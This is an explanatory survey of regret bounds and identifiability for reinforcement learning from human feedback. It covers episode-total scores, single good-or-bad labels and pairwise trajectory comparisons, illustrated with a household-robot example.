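# Human feedback models for reward in reinforcement learning theory, and the regret analysis they need

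## Reward, regret and what a feedback model has to state

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action in its environment, it receives a number called the reward, and it changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a rule that produces the right rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions a household robot and a car in busy traffic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the learner's behaviour instead, and the learner infers the reward from their judgements. Engineers have used RLHF for robots, computer games and, most visibly, large language models.

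Theorists study how fast a learner can improve from human feedback, and what it can never find out. A theorem about learning from people needs exact assumptions about what they see, what they base an answer on, and how often the answer is wrong. These assumptions make up a feedback model. The standard model in reinforcement learning, which is also the most convenient, provides a number for every step. Since 2020, theorists have been replacing it with models that are closer to what people do.

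### Episodes, policies and value

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has S states, A actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there. In the episodic version, the learner plays K episodes of H steps each and starts afresh after each episode.

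Suppose a household robot carries a cup from the kitchen to the living room once a day. It can go through the hallway, which is slow but always clear, or through the playroom, which is shorter but has toys on the floor on half the days. The process has four states (kitchen, hallway, clear playroom, cluttered playroom), and each episode has two steps, in which the robot chooses a door and then walks the route. The first step earns no reward, and the second earns 0.8 in the hallway, 1 in the clear playroom and 0.4 in the cluttered one.

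A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state at every step, and its value, V(π), is the average total reward it earns. The hallway policy has value 0.8 and the playroom policy has value ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.4 = 0.7, so the hallway policy is better, even though the playroom trajectory may be better in a given episode. Much of the theory deals with the gap between the trajectories people see when they give feedback and the policies the learner has to choose.

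### Regret

Regret is the value that the learner has lost, over all episodes, by not having played the best policy from the start. If π⋆ is the best policy and πₖ the policy played in episode k, then

Regret(K) = [V(π⋆) − V(π₁)] + [V(π⋆) − V(π₂)] + … + [V(π⋆) − V(π_K)].

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) uses this definition, with a starting state that may change between episodes. Its full name, cardinal regret, distinguishes it from dueling regret and KL-regularised regret. Dueling regret replaces V(πₖ) with the average value of the two policies being compared. In KL-regularised regret, the benchmark is the policy that best trades reward against distance from a reference policy.

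The most important property of regret is how it grows with the number of episodes, K. A robot that always takes the playroom loses 0.1 in every episode, so its regret is 10 after 100 episodes and 1,000 after 10,000. Growth in proportion to K means that the robot keeps making the same mistake at the same rate. A learner whose regret is √K also has a regret of 10 after 100 episodes, but after 10,000 episodes its regret is 100, an average of 0.01 per episode. Since each trip through the playroom loses 0.1, the learner has gone through the playroom in 1,000 of the 10,000 episodes, and its mistakes keep getting rarer. Theorists call regret sublinear when it grows more slowly than K.

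The factors multiplying √K also matter. If regret is 100√K, the average loss per episode takes a million episodes to fall to 0.1. Published bounds therefore include S, A, H and the number d of unknown reward parameters, but usually omit constants and logarithms.

Regret also depends on the true reward, which a learner with human feedback never observes, so nobody can measure regret directly on a running system. A regret bound holds only as far as the assumptions about the feedback hold.

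### The three parts of a feedback model

A score for every step is a poor model of the feedback people give. Efroni and colleagues point out that, for a self-driving car, someone would have to score every state-action pair, and might refuse such tedious work or take too long over it. In their second example, users of an interface with several screens lose patience as the questions multiply and judge the product more harshly, so the questions affect the answers. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the learner would have to wait for each score, and that people find it hard to score consistently. Even 1,000 episodes of 100 steps would require 100,000 scores. A bystander scoring the robot's first step, the choice of a door, would also have to guess what lay behind it.

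Any replacement has to state what the person sees, what quantity drives the answer, and how noise gets into it.

The person may see a single step, a segment, a whole episode, or several episodes side by side, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each choice. A whole episode gives the person context but leaves the learner to work out which step deserved the praise. A person who judges one episode alone has nothing to compare it with, so they have to keep their own standard consistent over time. A comparison provides a reference point, but a single answer carries little information.

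In most models, a person's answer depends on the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. The same person may answer the same question differently on two days, and theorists describe this noise with a link function, which turns a reward, or a difference of two rewards, into the probability of an answer.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) specify all three parts of their model in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. In each episode, labellers compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy, such as a controller that has already been approved. An ideal labeller's answer depends on the difference between the two trajectories' rewards, which need not decompose into per-step rewards. The learner knows the link function, which must be nondecreasing, not too steep, and symmetric, so that swapping the trajectories swaps the probabilities.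 Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, add the requirement that the learner show people only trajectories it has actually produced, because artificial ones, such as random pixels, may be hard to judge.

| Feedback model | What the person sees | What drives the answer | How noise enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | one state and action | the reward of that step | the number varies around its true mean |
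| Efroni and colleagues | one whole trajectory | the sum of its rewards | each reward in the sum varies around its mean |
| Wang and colleagues | two trajectories | the difference of their rewards | a coin flip whose odds follow from the link function |
| Shi and colleagues | the learner's trajectory and one from a reference policy | the difference as each source perceives it | a separate coin flip for each of M sources |

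The most common link function is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Applied to the difference between the rewards R of two trajectories, it gives the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a paper of 1952:

P(first preferred to second) = 1/(1 + e^(−(R(first) − R(second)))).

With a reward difference of 0, the person picks each trajectory half the time. With a difference of 1 they pick the better one 73% of the time, and with a difference of 5, 99.3%. In the robot's house, the hallway's reward is 0.4 higher than the cluttered playroom's, so the person picks the hallway in 60% of comparisons between them. Its reward is 0.2 lower than the clear playroom's, so they pick it over that room in 45%. The learner can estimate rewards from the person's answers by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that makes those answers most probable.

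The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and flattens quickly. Increasing the reward difference from 0 to 1 raises the probability that the better option is preferred by 23 percentage points, but increasing it from 5 to 6 raises it by less than half a point. The learner can therefore identify the better option from lopsided comparisons but learns little about the size of the difference. This loss of information enters regret bounds through the curvature factor, which is one over the smallest slope of the link function.

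### Which rewards the answers can tell apart

Some rewards remain indistinguishable no matter how many answers come in. For example, adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory changes neither the differences between rewards nor the answer probabilities. For this reason, Shi and colleagues state their guarantees in terms of comparison probabilities rather than the reward itself.

Identifiability is the question of which rewards produce the same answers. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sorts all reward functions into groups whose members would generate identical data. With enough data, the learner can find the group that contains the true reward but can't tell which member it is. This is harmless if all members lead to the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policies.

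For Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories, it is known exactly which reward functions give the same answers when trajectories are infinite and rewards are discounted. The answers determine the reward up to two kinds of change. The first is potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another without changing how trajectories compare. For example, adding 0.3 to the robot's reward when it enters the hallway and subtracting 0.3 when it leaves keeps every total the same. The second is any change to the reward of transitions that the learner can never reach. Neither change affects the best policy in the environment where the learning took place. The undetermined rewards can matter a great deal in another environment, since a robot that learned in a flat without stairs has no information about stairs. Exact numerical scores for whole trajectories would add only a little to what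 comparisons provide, because the only other thing they determine is the additive constant.

The result depends on noise in the person's answers, which helps the learner here. A person who never makes a mistake always prefers the clear playroom to the hallway, and the hallway to the cluttered playroom. That order fits the true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.4, under which the hallway is the better policy. It also fits rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.7, under which the playroom is better, with an average of 0.85. The learner can't distinguish the two cases from faultless answers, no matter how many it gets. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person prefers the hallway to the cluttered playroom 60% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second, so the learner can distinguish them by counting how often the person chooses the hallway.

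Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noise of this particular form provides information about the size of reward differences, while error-free comparisons give only their order, which is not enough when transitions are random. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by studying the link function. The data may not determine the best policy if the link jumps straight from 0 to 1, or if the learner does not know which of two candidate links is correct. Averaging over trajectories requires the sizes of reward differences, and the learner can infer those sizes from answer frequencies only if it knows the link.

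The theory recovers rewards from the pattern of people's errors, so those errors must follow the pattern it assumes. Skalse and colleagues assume infinite data and a correct noise model in their theorems, but expect neither assumption to hold exactly in practice.

### How a regret proof works

Identifiability concerns what a learner could determine from unlimited data. A regret bound also has to count what the learner loses while collecting the data. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) sets out the pattern that most of the proofs follow, using a simplified problem in which the learner makes one decision per round. That decision can be read as the choice of a policy.

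The learner first builds a confidence set of reward functions. After each episode, it keeps every function that fits the past answers almost as well as the best-fitting one, with a margin wide enough that the true reward stays in the set throughout with high probability. Squared error measures the fit to numerical scores. Logarithmic loss, which amounts to the likelihood, is better suited to yes-or-no answers, and Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) use it to build their sets in *Eluder dimension*.

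The learner then chooses a policy optimistically. For each policy, it computes the highest value that any reward function in the set would give, and it plays the policy for which this value is highest. Suppose the evidence so far allows a value between 0.6 and 0.9 for the hallway and between 0.4 and 1.0 for the playroom. The robot takes the playroom. If that is a mistake, evidence from trips through the playroom lowers its upper bound, and the robot switches to the hallway once that bound falls below 0.9. Optimism also lets the proof bound the loss without knowing the best policy, π⋆. Because the true reward is in the set, the optimistic value of the chosen policy is at least V(π⋆). The loss in an episode is therefore at most the optimistic value of the policy played minus its true value. If the playroom's true value is 0.7, this difference is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. The proof then only has to bound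 this overestimate.

The last step uses the eluder dimension to limit how often that overestimate can be large. For a given threshold ε, the eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of decisions in which each entry could still surprise the learner, meaning that two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier entries but differ by more than ε on this one. The number of episodes with an overestimate above α is then at most about the eluder dimension divided by α², times a factor for the width of the confidence set. Halving α quadruples this bound, which leads to the square root in the regret. Summing the overestimates over all K episodes gives regret of order √(d_E · K · log N), where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d_E is the eluder dimension.

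Both d_E and N have to appear. *Foundations* gives an example with A actions, where one has reward 1 and the rest have reward ½. There are only A candidate functions, and log A is small, but the learner may have to try nearly all the actions because trying one reveals almost nothing about the others. In a class with d linear parameters, each trial gives information about many other actions, and the eluder dimension is only about d · log(1/ε).

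*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) introduced the eluder dimension, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) applied it to reinforcement learning, and *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) still starts from the same definition. For a single artificial neuron of the ReLU type, the eluder dimension is exponential in d. Other algorithms achieve regret polynomial in d for one version of that class, so the exponential value is partly a flaw of the measure. Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that for logistic models, too, the dimension can grow exponentially with the range of the parameters if the number of parameters grows with that range. The exponent in their bound is divided by 4,300, so the theorem does more to establish exponential growth than to show that the dimension is harmfully large at moderate ranges. To keep this growth out of the leading term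 of the regret, they count surprises only among functions already close to the truth.

In a full decision process, the proof also needs estimates and margins for the transition probabilities if they are unknown. The learner chooses a policy but gets feedback only on the one trajectory it produced, and Efroni and colleagues needed a new lemma to show that this difference adds little regret over many episodes. A regret bound counts episodes and does not measure computing time, yet the optimistic choice can be very hard to compute. In their setting, it requires solving a maximisation problem of a kind that is NP-hard in general.

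The first step relies on the feedback model. If people's answers follow a different link function from the assumed one, or are systematically biased, the confidence set may exclude the true reward. The optimistic value is then no longer guaranteed to exceed V(π⋆), which the rest of the argument requires.

Optimism can also be the wrong strategy when the model is correct. *Foundations* describes a problem with A ordinary actions and a few extra ones that never give a reward and sometimes carry a penalty, but whose outcomes reveal the binary digits of the best ordinary action's index. With 1,024 ordinary actions, ten extra ones are enough. An optimistic learner never tries them, because no reward function in its set makes any of them the best choice, and its regret is of order √(A · K). A learner that tries each extra action a few times quickly identifies the best ordinary action. Kaufmann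 and colleagues point out the same conflict in learning from human feedback, where the behaviour that would teach the learner most about what people want may be behaviour it already expects them to dislike.

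## One score or one label per episode (from 2020)

Theorists first dropped the assumption that somebody scores every step. In the model of Efroni and colleagues, the learner observes every state and action in an episode but receives only one number at the end, the sum of the episode's rewards.

### Working back from totals to step rewards

Each episode's total reward gives the learner one equation about the unknown step rewards. Suppose an episode has four steps and there are only two state-action pairs, with rewards x and y. In one episode the learner visits the first pair three times and the second once, and the total is 1.1. In the next it visits the first pair once and the second three times, and the total is 1.7. The equations 3x + y = 1.1 and x + 3y = 1.7 give x = 0.2 and y = 0.5.

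Real totals are noisy, so the learner collects many more equations than it has unknowns and looks for the rewards that fit them best. Write r for the list of SA unknown rewards and n_k for the list of visit counts in episode k. The least-squares estimate is the r that minimises

[(n_1 · r − total_1)² + (n_2 · r − total_2)² + …] + λ‖r‖²,

where the penalty λ‖r‖² keeps the answer unique while there are still few episodes.

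Some step rewards cannot be determined separately from episode totals. In the robot's house, choosing the hallway door and walking down the hallway always occur together, so the totals determine only the sum of their rewards. That sum is enough to compare policies, because every policy that collects one of the rewards also collects the other.

The same equations connect the problem to linear bandits, a well-understood problem in which the learner repeatedly picks a vector from a fixed set and receives its inner product with an unknown vector, plus noise. A policy's value is the inner product of its expected visit counts and the step rewards. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, choosing a policy therefore means picking a known vector of SA expected visit counts. OFUL, an optimistic algorithm, has regret of order m√K on linear bandits with m unknowns.

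The proof for OFUL relies on the elliptical potential lemma, which serves the same purpose for linear problems as the eluder dimension does in general. Each time the learner adds a chosen vector to its data, its uncertainty in that direction shrinks. With m unknowns, the uncertainties at the chosen vectors therefore sum to at most about √(mK) over K rounds.

With trajectory feedback, the learner picks a vector of expected counts, but its data contain the counts that actually occurred. The playroom policy has expected counts of ½ for the clear playroom and ½ for the cluttered one, but each trip goes through one or the other. The regret depends on the uncertainty at the expected counts. Using the expected counts in the regression would remove this mismatch, but a learner that has to estimate the transition probabilities would get those counts wrong and distort its reward estimates, whereas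 it observes the actual counts exactly.

Efroni and colleagues therefore derived a new version of the lemma. The expected counts are the average of the counts that could occur, and the uncertainty at an average is never larger than the average of the uncertainties. Each episode draws one of those uncertainties at random. The differences between the drawn values and the average have mean zero, so they add up to only about √K over K episodes. The usual lemma bounds the sum of the drawn values.

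### Regret bounds for a stable reward

For known transition probabilities and step rewards between 0 and 1, this argument gives a regret of order SAH√K. It relies on an optimistic choice that is NP-hard to compute in general. Efroni and colleagues also analyse Thompson sampling, in which the learner adds random noise to its reward estimates, with more noise where it has less data, and plays the best policy for the perturbed rewards. Finding that policy is an ordinary planning problem, but the regret increases by a factor of √(SA), to order (SA)^(3/2)H√K.

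If the transition probabilities are unknown too, the learner adds a bonus of about H/√n to the reward of a state-action pair it has visited n times, which draws it towards rarely visited pairs. The regret is then of order S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K if SA is at least H.

With S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and H = 10 steps, a learner can lose at most 10 per episode, so a regret bound is informative only when it is below 10K. With known transitions, the bound is 400√K, which drops below 10K after 1,600 episodes. With unknown transitions, it is about 25,300√K, which drops below 10K after 6.4 million episodes. A person who scored one episode per minute would need twelve years without a break to score that many. Both bounds omit constants and logarithms, which would increase these episode counts. An actual learner may do far better than its worst-case bound.

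### Ratings that change between episodes

Efroni and colleagues assume that the average reward of each state-action pair never changes. But a person who scores thousands of trips may become stricter or start to care about something else. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2021) lets an adversary choose a new reward function for every episode.

This changes the meaning of regret, because no single policy is best in every episode. The learner is now compared with the one policy that would have earned the most over all K episodes. Low regret means that the learner did well as measured by the scores it received. If the person's standards drifted away from what they really wanted, the bound doesn't guarantee that the learner did what they wanted.

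The 2021 regret bound of H⁵S⁶A^(5/2)√K was very large. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, reduced it by changing the quantity that the learner estimates. Standard algorithms compare actions by the reward still to come, which can't be determined from an episode's total. Lancewicki and Mansour compare them by the average total of the whole episode, given that the learner took a certain action in a certain state at a certain step. This average also includes the reward earned before that step, but that reward doesn't depend on the action taken afterwards, so the differences between actions stay the same.

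The learner can estimate the new quantity from episode totals alone. For a given state and action, it divides the total of each episode that passes through them by the probability of doing so, counts every other episode as zero, and averages over all episodes. The actual algorithm slightly increases the divisor to keep rare events from producing huge estimates.

With known transitions, Lancewicki and Mansour obtain regret of order H²√(SAK) + H³√K. They also prove that no algorithm can beat H²√(SAK) against an adversary, so their bound is optimal up to logarithms when SA is at least H². If the learner could see every step's reward, the optimal regret would be H√(SAK), which is smaller by a factor of H.

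Efroni and colleagues had left open whether known transitions allow lower regret than SA√(HK), the optimal regret for a general linear bandit with their noise level. For a fixed starting state, the newer bound also applies to stable rewards and is smaller than SA√(HK) whenever SA exceeds H³, so known transitions do allow lower regret in large state spaces.

For unknown transitions, Lancewicki and Mansour prove a bound of H³S√(AK). To compare it with the older bounds on a common scale, the table below assumes that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and that rewards and transitions may differ from step to step. Each state then counts as H separate states, which multiplies Efroni and colleagues' bound by H². The last column gives the number of episodes after which a bound's leading terms fall below the trivial bound of 10K for S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10.

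| Source | Transitions | Rewards | Regret | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | unknown | stable | H^(7/2)S²A^(3/2)√K | 64 billion |
| *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* | unknown | adversarial | H⁵S⁶A^(5/2)√K | 10²³ |
| Lancewicki and Mansour | unknown | adversarial | H³S√(AK) | 4 million |
| Lancewicki and Mansour | known | adversarial | H²√(SAK) + H³√K | 27,000 |

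The figure of 64 billion applies only if rewards and transitions vary within an episode. Otherwise, the original figure of 6.4 million applies, and the newer bound improves on it only modestly.

All these bounds grow with the number of states. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) removes that dependence for problems where rewards and transitions are linear in d known features of the state and action. Lancewicki and Mansour report regret of order √(d⁵H⁷K). For a plain table of states and actions, their rate matches Efroni and colleagues' converted bound.

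*Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent bounds. Its algorithm has regret of order √K when an adversary picks the rewards. When the rewards come from a fixed distribution, the regret grows as a power of log K, or as log K if the transitions are known. The algorithm doesn't need to be told in advance how the rewards are generated.

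The logarithmic bound depends on the gap, which is how far an action falls short of the best one in the same state. With known transitions, the regret is of order log K times the sum of one over each gap. In the robot's house, the only inferior choice is the playroom door, with a gap of 0.1. The regret is about 10 · log K, or 92 after 10,000 episodes and 138 after a million, compared with 100 and 1,000 for √K. The advantage disappears when the gap is tiny. A gap of 0.001 gives 13,800 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √K.

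With unknown transitions, the adversarial bound of Ito and colleagues is H^(5/2)S√(A(A + H)K) on the table's scale, √(1 + A/H) times that of Lancewicki and Mansour. In the example, the bound becomes useful after 5.6 million episodes instead of 4 million. Ito and colleagues' own comparison puts the older bound lower by another factor of √H, but this doesn't follow from the conversion rule they give. In return for the small loss, their algorithm does much better when rewards are stable. It also tolerates some disturbance. If the regret under stable rewards is U, and someone then distorts the rewards by a total amount C, the regret rises to at most about U + √(UC).

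Ito and colleagues require only that the final score equal the true total on average. If a trip's true total is 0.8, a person who labels it "good" with probability 0.8 and "bad" otherwise fits their model. Yes-or-no answers therefore fit as long as the probability of a yes increases linearly with the total.

### One good-or-bad label

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) models people's answers with a logistic curve instead of a straight line. Its example is a robot that folds a pile of clothes. A person can check at the end whether the clothes are folded, but can't easily say how much each movement contributed.

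The learner describes each trajectory by a list φ of d known features. The person calls the trajectory good with probability σ(w · φ), where σ is the logistic function and w is a list of d unknown weights. The learner knows only that w has length at most B. Since φ has length at most 1, the score w · φ lies between −B and B. The value of a policy is its probability of getting a good label, and the regret is the expected number of good labels lost.

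Under this model, the best policy may depend on everything that has happened in the episode. Suppose the robot runs two errands in an episode and gets one label at the end. For the second errand, it can take the hallway, which adds 0.2 to the score, or the playroom, which adds 2 or subtracts 2 with equal probability. A learner that maximised the average score would always take the hallway.

If the first errand went badly and the score stands at −3, the hallway leads to a good label with probability σ(−2.8), about 6%. For the playroom, the probability is the average of σ(−1) and σ(−5), about 14%, so the robot should choose the playroom. If the first errand went well and the score stands at 3, the probabilities are 96% for the hallway and 86% for the playroom, so the robot should choose the hallway. The robot is in the same state in both cases, so a Markov policy, which looks only at the current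 state and step, can't distinguish between them.

Chatterji and colleagues therefore let policies depend on the whole history. Their learner estimates w by penalised maximum likelihood, adds margins for its uncertainty about w and about the transitions, and plays the policy with the highest resulting success probability. They prove that with high probability the regret is at most of order

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd) · (d³ + B^(3/2))] · √K + (H + S)HSA,

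where κ is the curvature factor. The regret is sublinear even though a person provides only one bit of information per episode.

The bound comes without a practical way to compute the policy. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version under two further conditions. A trajectory's features must be the sum of the features of its steps, and for every direction in feature space, some policy must produce trajectories that extend far enough in that direction. In episode t, the learner explores with probability 1/t^(1/3) and otherwise follows its best guess. Over a million episodes, it explores in about 15,000. Regret over K episodes grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K.

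### The curvature factor

The score is hard to estimate from the frequency of "good" answers where the logistic curve is flat. If the frequency is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the estimate is off by 0.004 at a score of 0, but by about 0.15 at a score of 5, where the slope is about 1/150.

For scores up to B, the smallest slope gives a curvature factor κ of e^B + 2 + e^(−B). The table shows how κ affects the theorem's bound for S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and d = 5 features. A learner can lose at most one good label per episode, so the trivial bound is K. The last column gives the number of episodes after which the main part of the new bound falls below K. The table again omits constants and logarithms.

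| Largest score B | Curvature factor κ | "Bad" labels for a trajectory with the largest score | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 in 4 | 1 million |
| 5 | 150 | 1 in 149 | 17 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 2.7 billion |

The third column shows why labels give little information about high scores. To learn whether a trajectory scores 9 or 10, the learner has to compare how often people call it bad, and at 10 that happens once in 22,000 episodes.

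The regret grows with the square root of κ. Because the average loss per episode falls only as 1/√K, the number of episodes needed for a given average loss grows in proportion to κ. Raising the largest score from 1 to 10 multiplies this part of the requirement by more than 4,000. The requirement also depends on the number of features, d. With one feature for every combination of state, action and step, d is 400, and the example needs more than 10¹⁸ episodes even at B = 1. The theorem shows that learning is possible, but it gives no useful estimate of how long it takes.

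The dependence on κ may also be stronger than necessary. Value in this model is the probability of a good label, and an error in the score hardly changes that probability where the curve is flat. Later algorithms avoid exponential dependence on the reward scale in some settings.

### What missing step rewards cost

The upper bounds for totals and labels are larger than those for step rewards, but an upper bound may be large because the proof is weak. From 2025 on, theorists tried to measure how much the missing information itself hurts learning, mostly in offline learning. In this setting, the learner receives n recorded trajectories with their totals and has to pick a policy without playing any episodes. Theorists therefore measure the shortfall ε instead of regret, where ε is the value of the best policy minus the value of the chosen one.

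Offline results depend on how well the recordings cover the behaviour of the best policy. Suppose the recordings come from a program that flips a coin between two actions at each of 20 steps. The best policy takes each of its actions twice as often as the program did, so the coverage coefficient C for state-action pairs is 2, but the whole sequence of best actions appears in only about one recording in a million. A total depends on the whole trajectory, so many researchers expected learning from totals to require coverage of whole trajectories.

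Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that coverage of state-action pairs is enough. Because of the Markov property, recordings that pass through the same state combine many different beginnings with many different endings. If a reward estimate gets the total reward right for nearly all of these recordings, its error must be almost the same on every beginning, and its error on the endings must be the opposite. The errors then also cancel for a new policy that combines beginnings and endings differently.

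The method splits the recordings in half. It fits step rewards to the totals in one half by least squares, fills in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any offline algorithm designed for step rewards. For totals between 0 and 1, filling in the rewards adds an error of order H^(3/2)√(C/n), apart from a logarithmic factor for the number of candidate reward functions. In this simple version, the recordings must cover every policy the algorithm might choose.

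Jia and colleagues also examine a popular shortcut for training language models to reason, which is to derive a score for each step from final outcomes. One possible score is the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the current policy's average choice in that state. On average, the sum of these advantages along another policy's trajectories equals the difference between the two policies' values, so maximising it leads to the best policy. Another possible score is the expected reward from that action onwards. Summing these scores counts later rewards several times, and Jia and colleagues show that this can lead to a worse policy.

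Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine more exactly how much data is needed to learn from total rewards. With step rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm has a shortfall of order H²√(C/n), and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this except by logarithmic factors. A shortfall of ε therefore takes about H⁴/ε² trajectories when coverage is good, compared with a known lower bound of H³/ε² for learning from step rewards.

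Ren and Xie's hard case is a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so the learner has nothing to explore and no transitions to estimate. They attribute the extra factor of H entirely to compressing H rewards into one number, but a rough count suggests that the noise in that number matters too. The proof allows labels that equal the total reward only on average and can be off by as much as H. After n trajectories, the learner then knows each step's reward to within about H/√n, and the errors over H steps add up to H²/√n. If the label were the exact sum of H independent step rewards, as in Efroni and colleagues' model, its noise would be only about √H. The same count would then give a total error of H^(3/2)/√n on this chain, which corresponds to H³/ε² trajectories for an error of ε.

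Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, also find that outcome feedback worsens the bound by about a factor of H when the learner has to gather its own data. Their bound depends on coverability, C_cov, rather than directly on the number of states. Coverability is the coverage coefficient of the best possible data distribution, taken over all policies the learner might choose.

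The learner has to estimate rewards and values together. Chen and colleagues give an example of a learner that instead first picks the best-fitting rewards and then explores optimistically using them. A wrong reward model can keep this learner in a region where no new data correct the mistake, however long it explores.

In the table, step rewards again lie between 0 and 1. Jia et al. and Chen et al. instead scale the total reward per episode to at most 1, so converting their trajectory counts to the table's scale multiplies them by H². Here d is the number of parameters in the reward and value functions. The offline rows omit d.

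| Source | Setting | Trajectories with totals only | Trajectories with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | offline | H⁵C/ε² to fill in the rewards | depends on the offline algorithm |
| Ren and Xie | offline | H⁴C/ε², and at least H⁴/ε² | at least H³/ε² |
| Chen and colleagues | online | H⁵C_cov · d/ε² | about H⁴C_cov · d/ε² |

The online figure is not a regret bound, because for each policy under consideration the learner plays H exploratory episodes. In these, it follows the policy for part of the episode and then switches to a fixed reference policy that may earn very little. If transitions are deterministic, Chen and colleagues don't need these exploratory episodes. The reward of a step then equals the value before it minus the value after it, so the learner can fit values directly to the episode totals. It plays each chosen policy from start to finish, and the theorem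 bounds the average loss per episode, which is the regret divided by K.

### When outcomes hide the steps

Without suitable conditions, learning from one score per episode can be harder than learning from per-step rewards by much more than a factor of H. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems with known transitions, in which each step's reward depends on d unknown parameters through a simple curve. A learner that observes both step rewards needs about d²/ε² episodes, but one that observes only their sum needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

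They prove this by showing that the sum is as hard to learn from as a ReLU bandit. In the hard versions of that problem, the reward is zero unless the action points close to an unknown direction, and the number of directions to try is exponential in the dimension d. The learner can infer something about the direction from each step's reward, but that information is lost when the two rewards are added. This doesn't contradict the general bound of Chen and colleagues, because such a problem has so many different actions that its coverability is also exponential. But the example shows that guarantees that assume a simple form for each step's reward can fail when the learner sees only the total.

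Ren and Xie find another exponential case, in which the outcome is not a sum. Each step either succeeds or fails, and the person calls the episode good only if every step succeeded, which is a natural way to judge whether a task was completed. The problem then resembles a combination lock with H binary digits. Recordings of random attempts almost never contain a success, and a failure rules out only one combination. Even with deterministic transitions and C at most 2, the learner needs on the order of 2^H recordings. For H = 20, the learner needs at least 262,000 recordings by their bound to bring the expected shortfall below 1/8. If each step were labeled, a few recordings would be enough to reveal each digit.

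Other rules for combining steps fall between sums and locks, and Ren and Xie use two coefficients to identify those that permit efficient learning. The reward process coefficient is the largest ratio of the squared difference between two candidate reward functions' step rewards to the squared difference between the outcomes they predict. A large value means that very different step rewards produce almost the same outcomes. For the lock with uniformly random recordings, it is at least 2^(H−1), because two combinations that differ in one digit predict different outcomes for only two of the 2^H possible attempts.

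The Bellman inverse coefficient measures a similar loss during planning, when the learner works backwards from the last step and combines each step's reward with the value of what follows. For sums it equals 1, since adding the same future value to two rewards leaves their difference unchanged. If both coefficients are moderate, and the outcome depends linearly on the value of what follows each step, the number of recordings grows only polynomially with H. The learner must also know the rule the person uses to combine the steps.

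## Comparisons of two trajectories (from 2021)

When people compare two trajectories instead of scoring one, the learner must also choose which two to produce.

### Dueling bandits

This decision first came up in web search. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted a search engine to learn from its users' clicks. Raw clicks are misleading because users tend to click the top results whether or not they are relevant. But an engine can merge the results of two ranking methods into one list, and the clicks then indicate which method the user prefers.

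They named the resulting problem "dueling bandits". In each round the learner picks two options and observes which one wins. A link function maps the difference in their hidden quality to the probability that one beats the other. Each option picked adds regret equal to the probability that the best option would beat it, minus ½, so picking the best option twice adds no regret. In the search example, the regret counts the users who would have preferred the best ranking to the ones they got.

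Their algorithm represents a ranking method as d numbers. It changes them slightly in a random direction, compares the two versions, and takes a small step in that direction if the changed version wins. If quality is a smooth, strictly concave function of the d numbers, the regret is at most of order √d · K^(3/4). For a finite list of options, Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009) achieved optimal regret, up to a constant factor, in *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem*.

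Dueling bandits are reinforcement learning with one-step episodes (H = 1). In longer episodes, the learner chooses policies, but people see only the trajectories those policies produce. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2020) extended dueling bandits to this setting and proved that the regret is asymptotically sublinear. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) bounded the regret for a finite number of rounds.

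### The model and its regret

In each of K rounds, the learner picks two policies, πₖ and πₖ′, and plays one episode with each. A person then chooses the better trajectory. As in Chatterji and colleagues' model of good-or-bad labels, each trajectory has a list φ of d known features and a score w · φ with unknown weights w. The person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these scores as the rewards.

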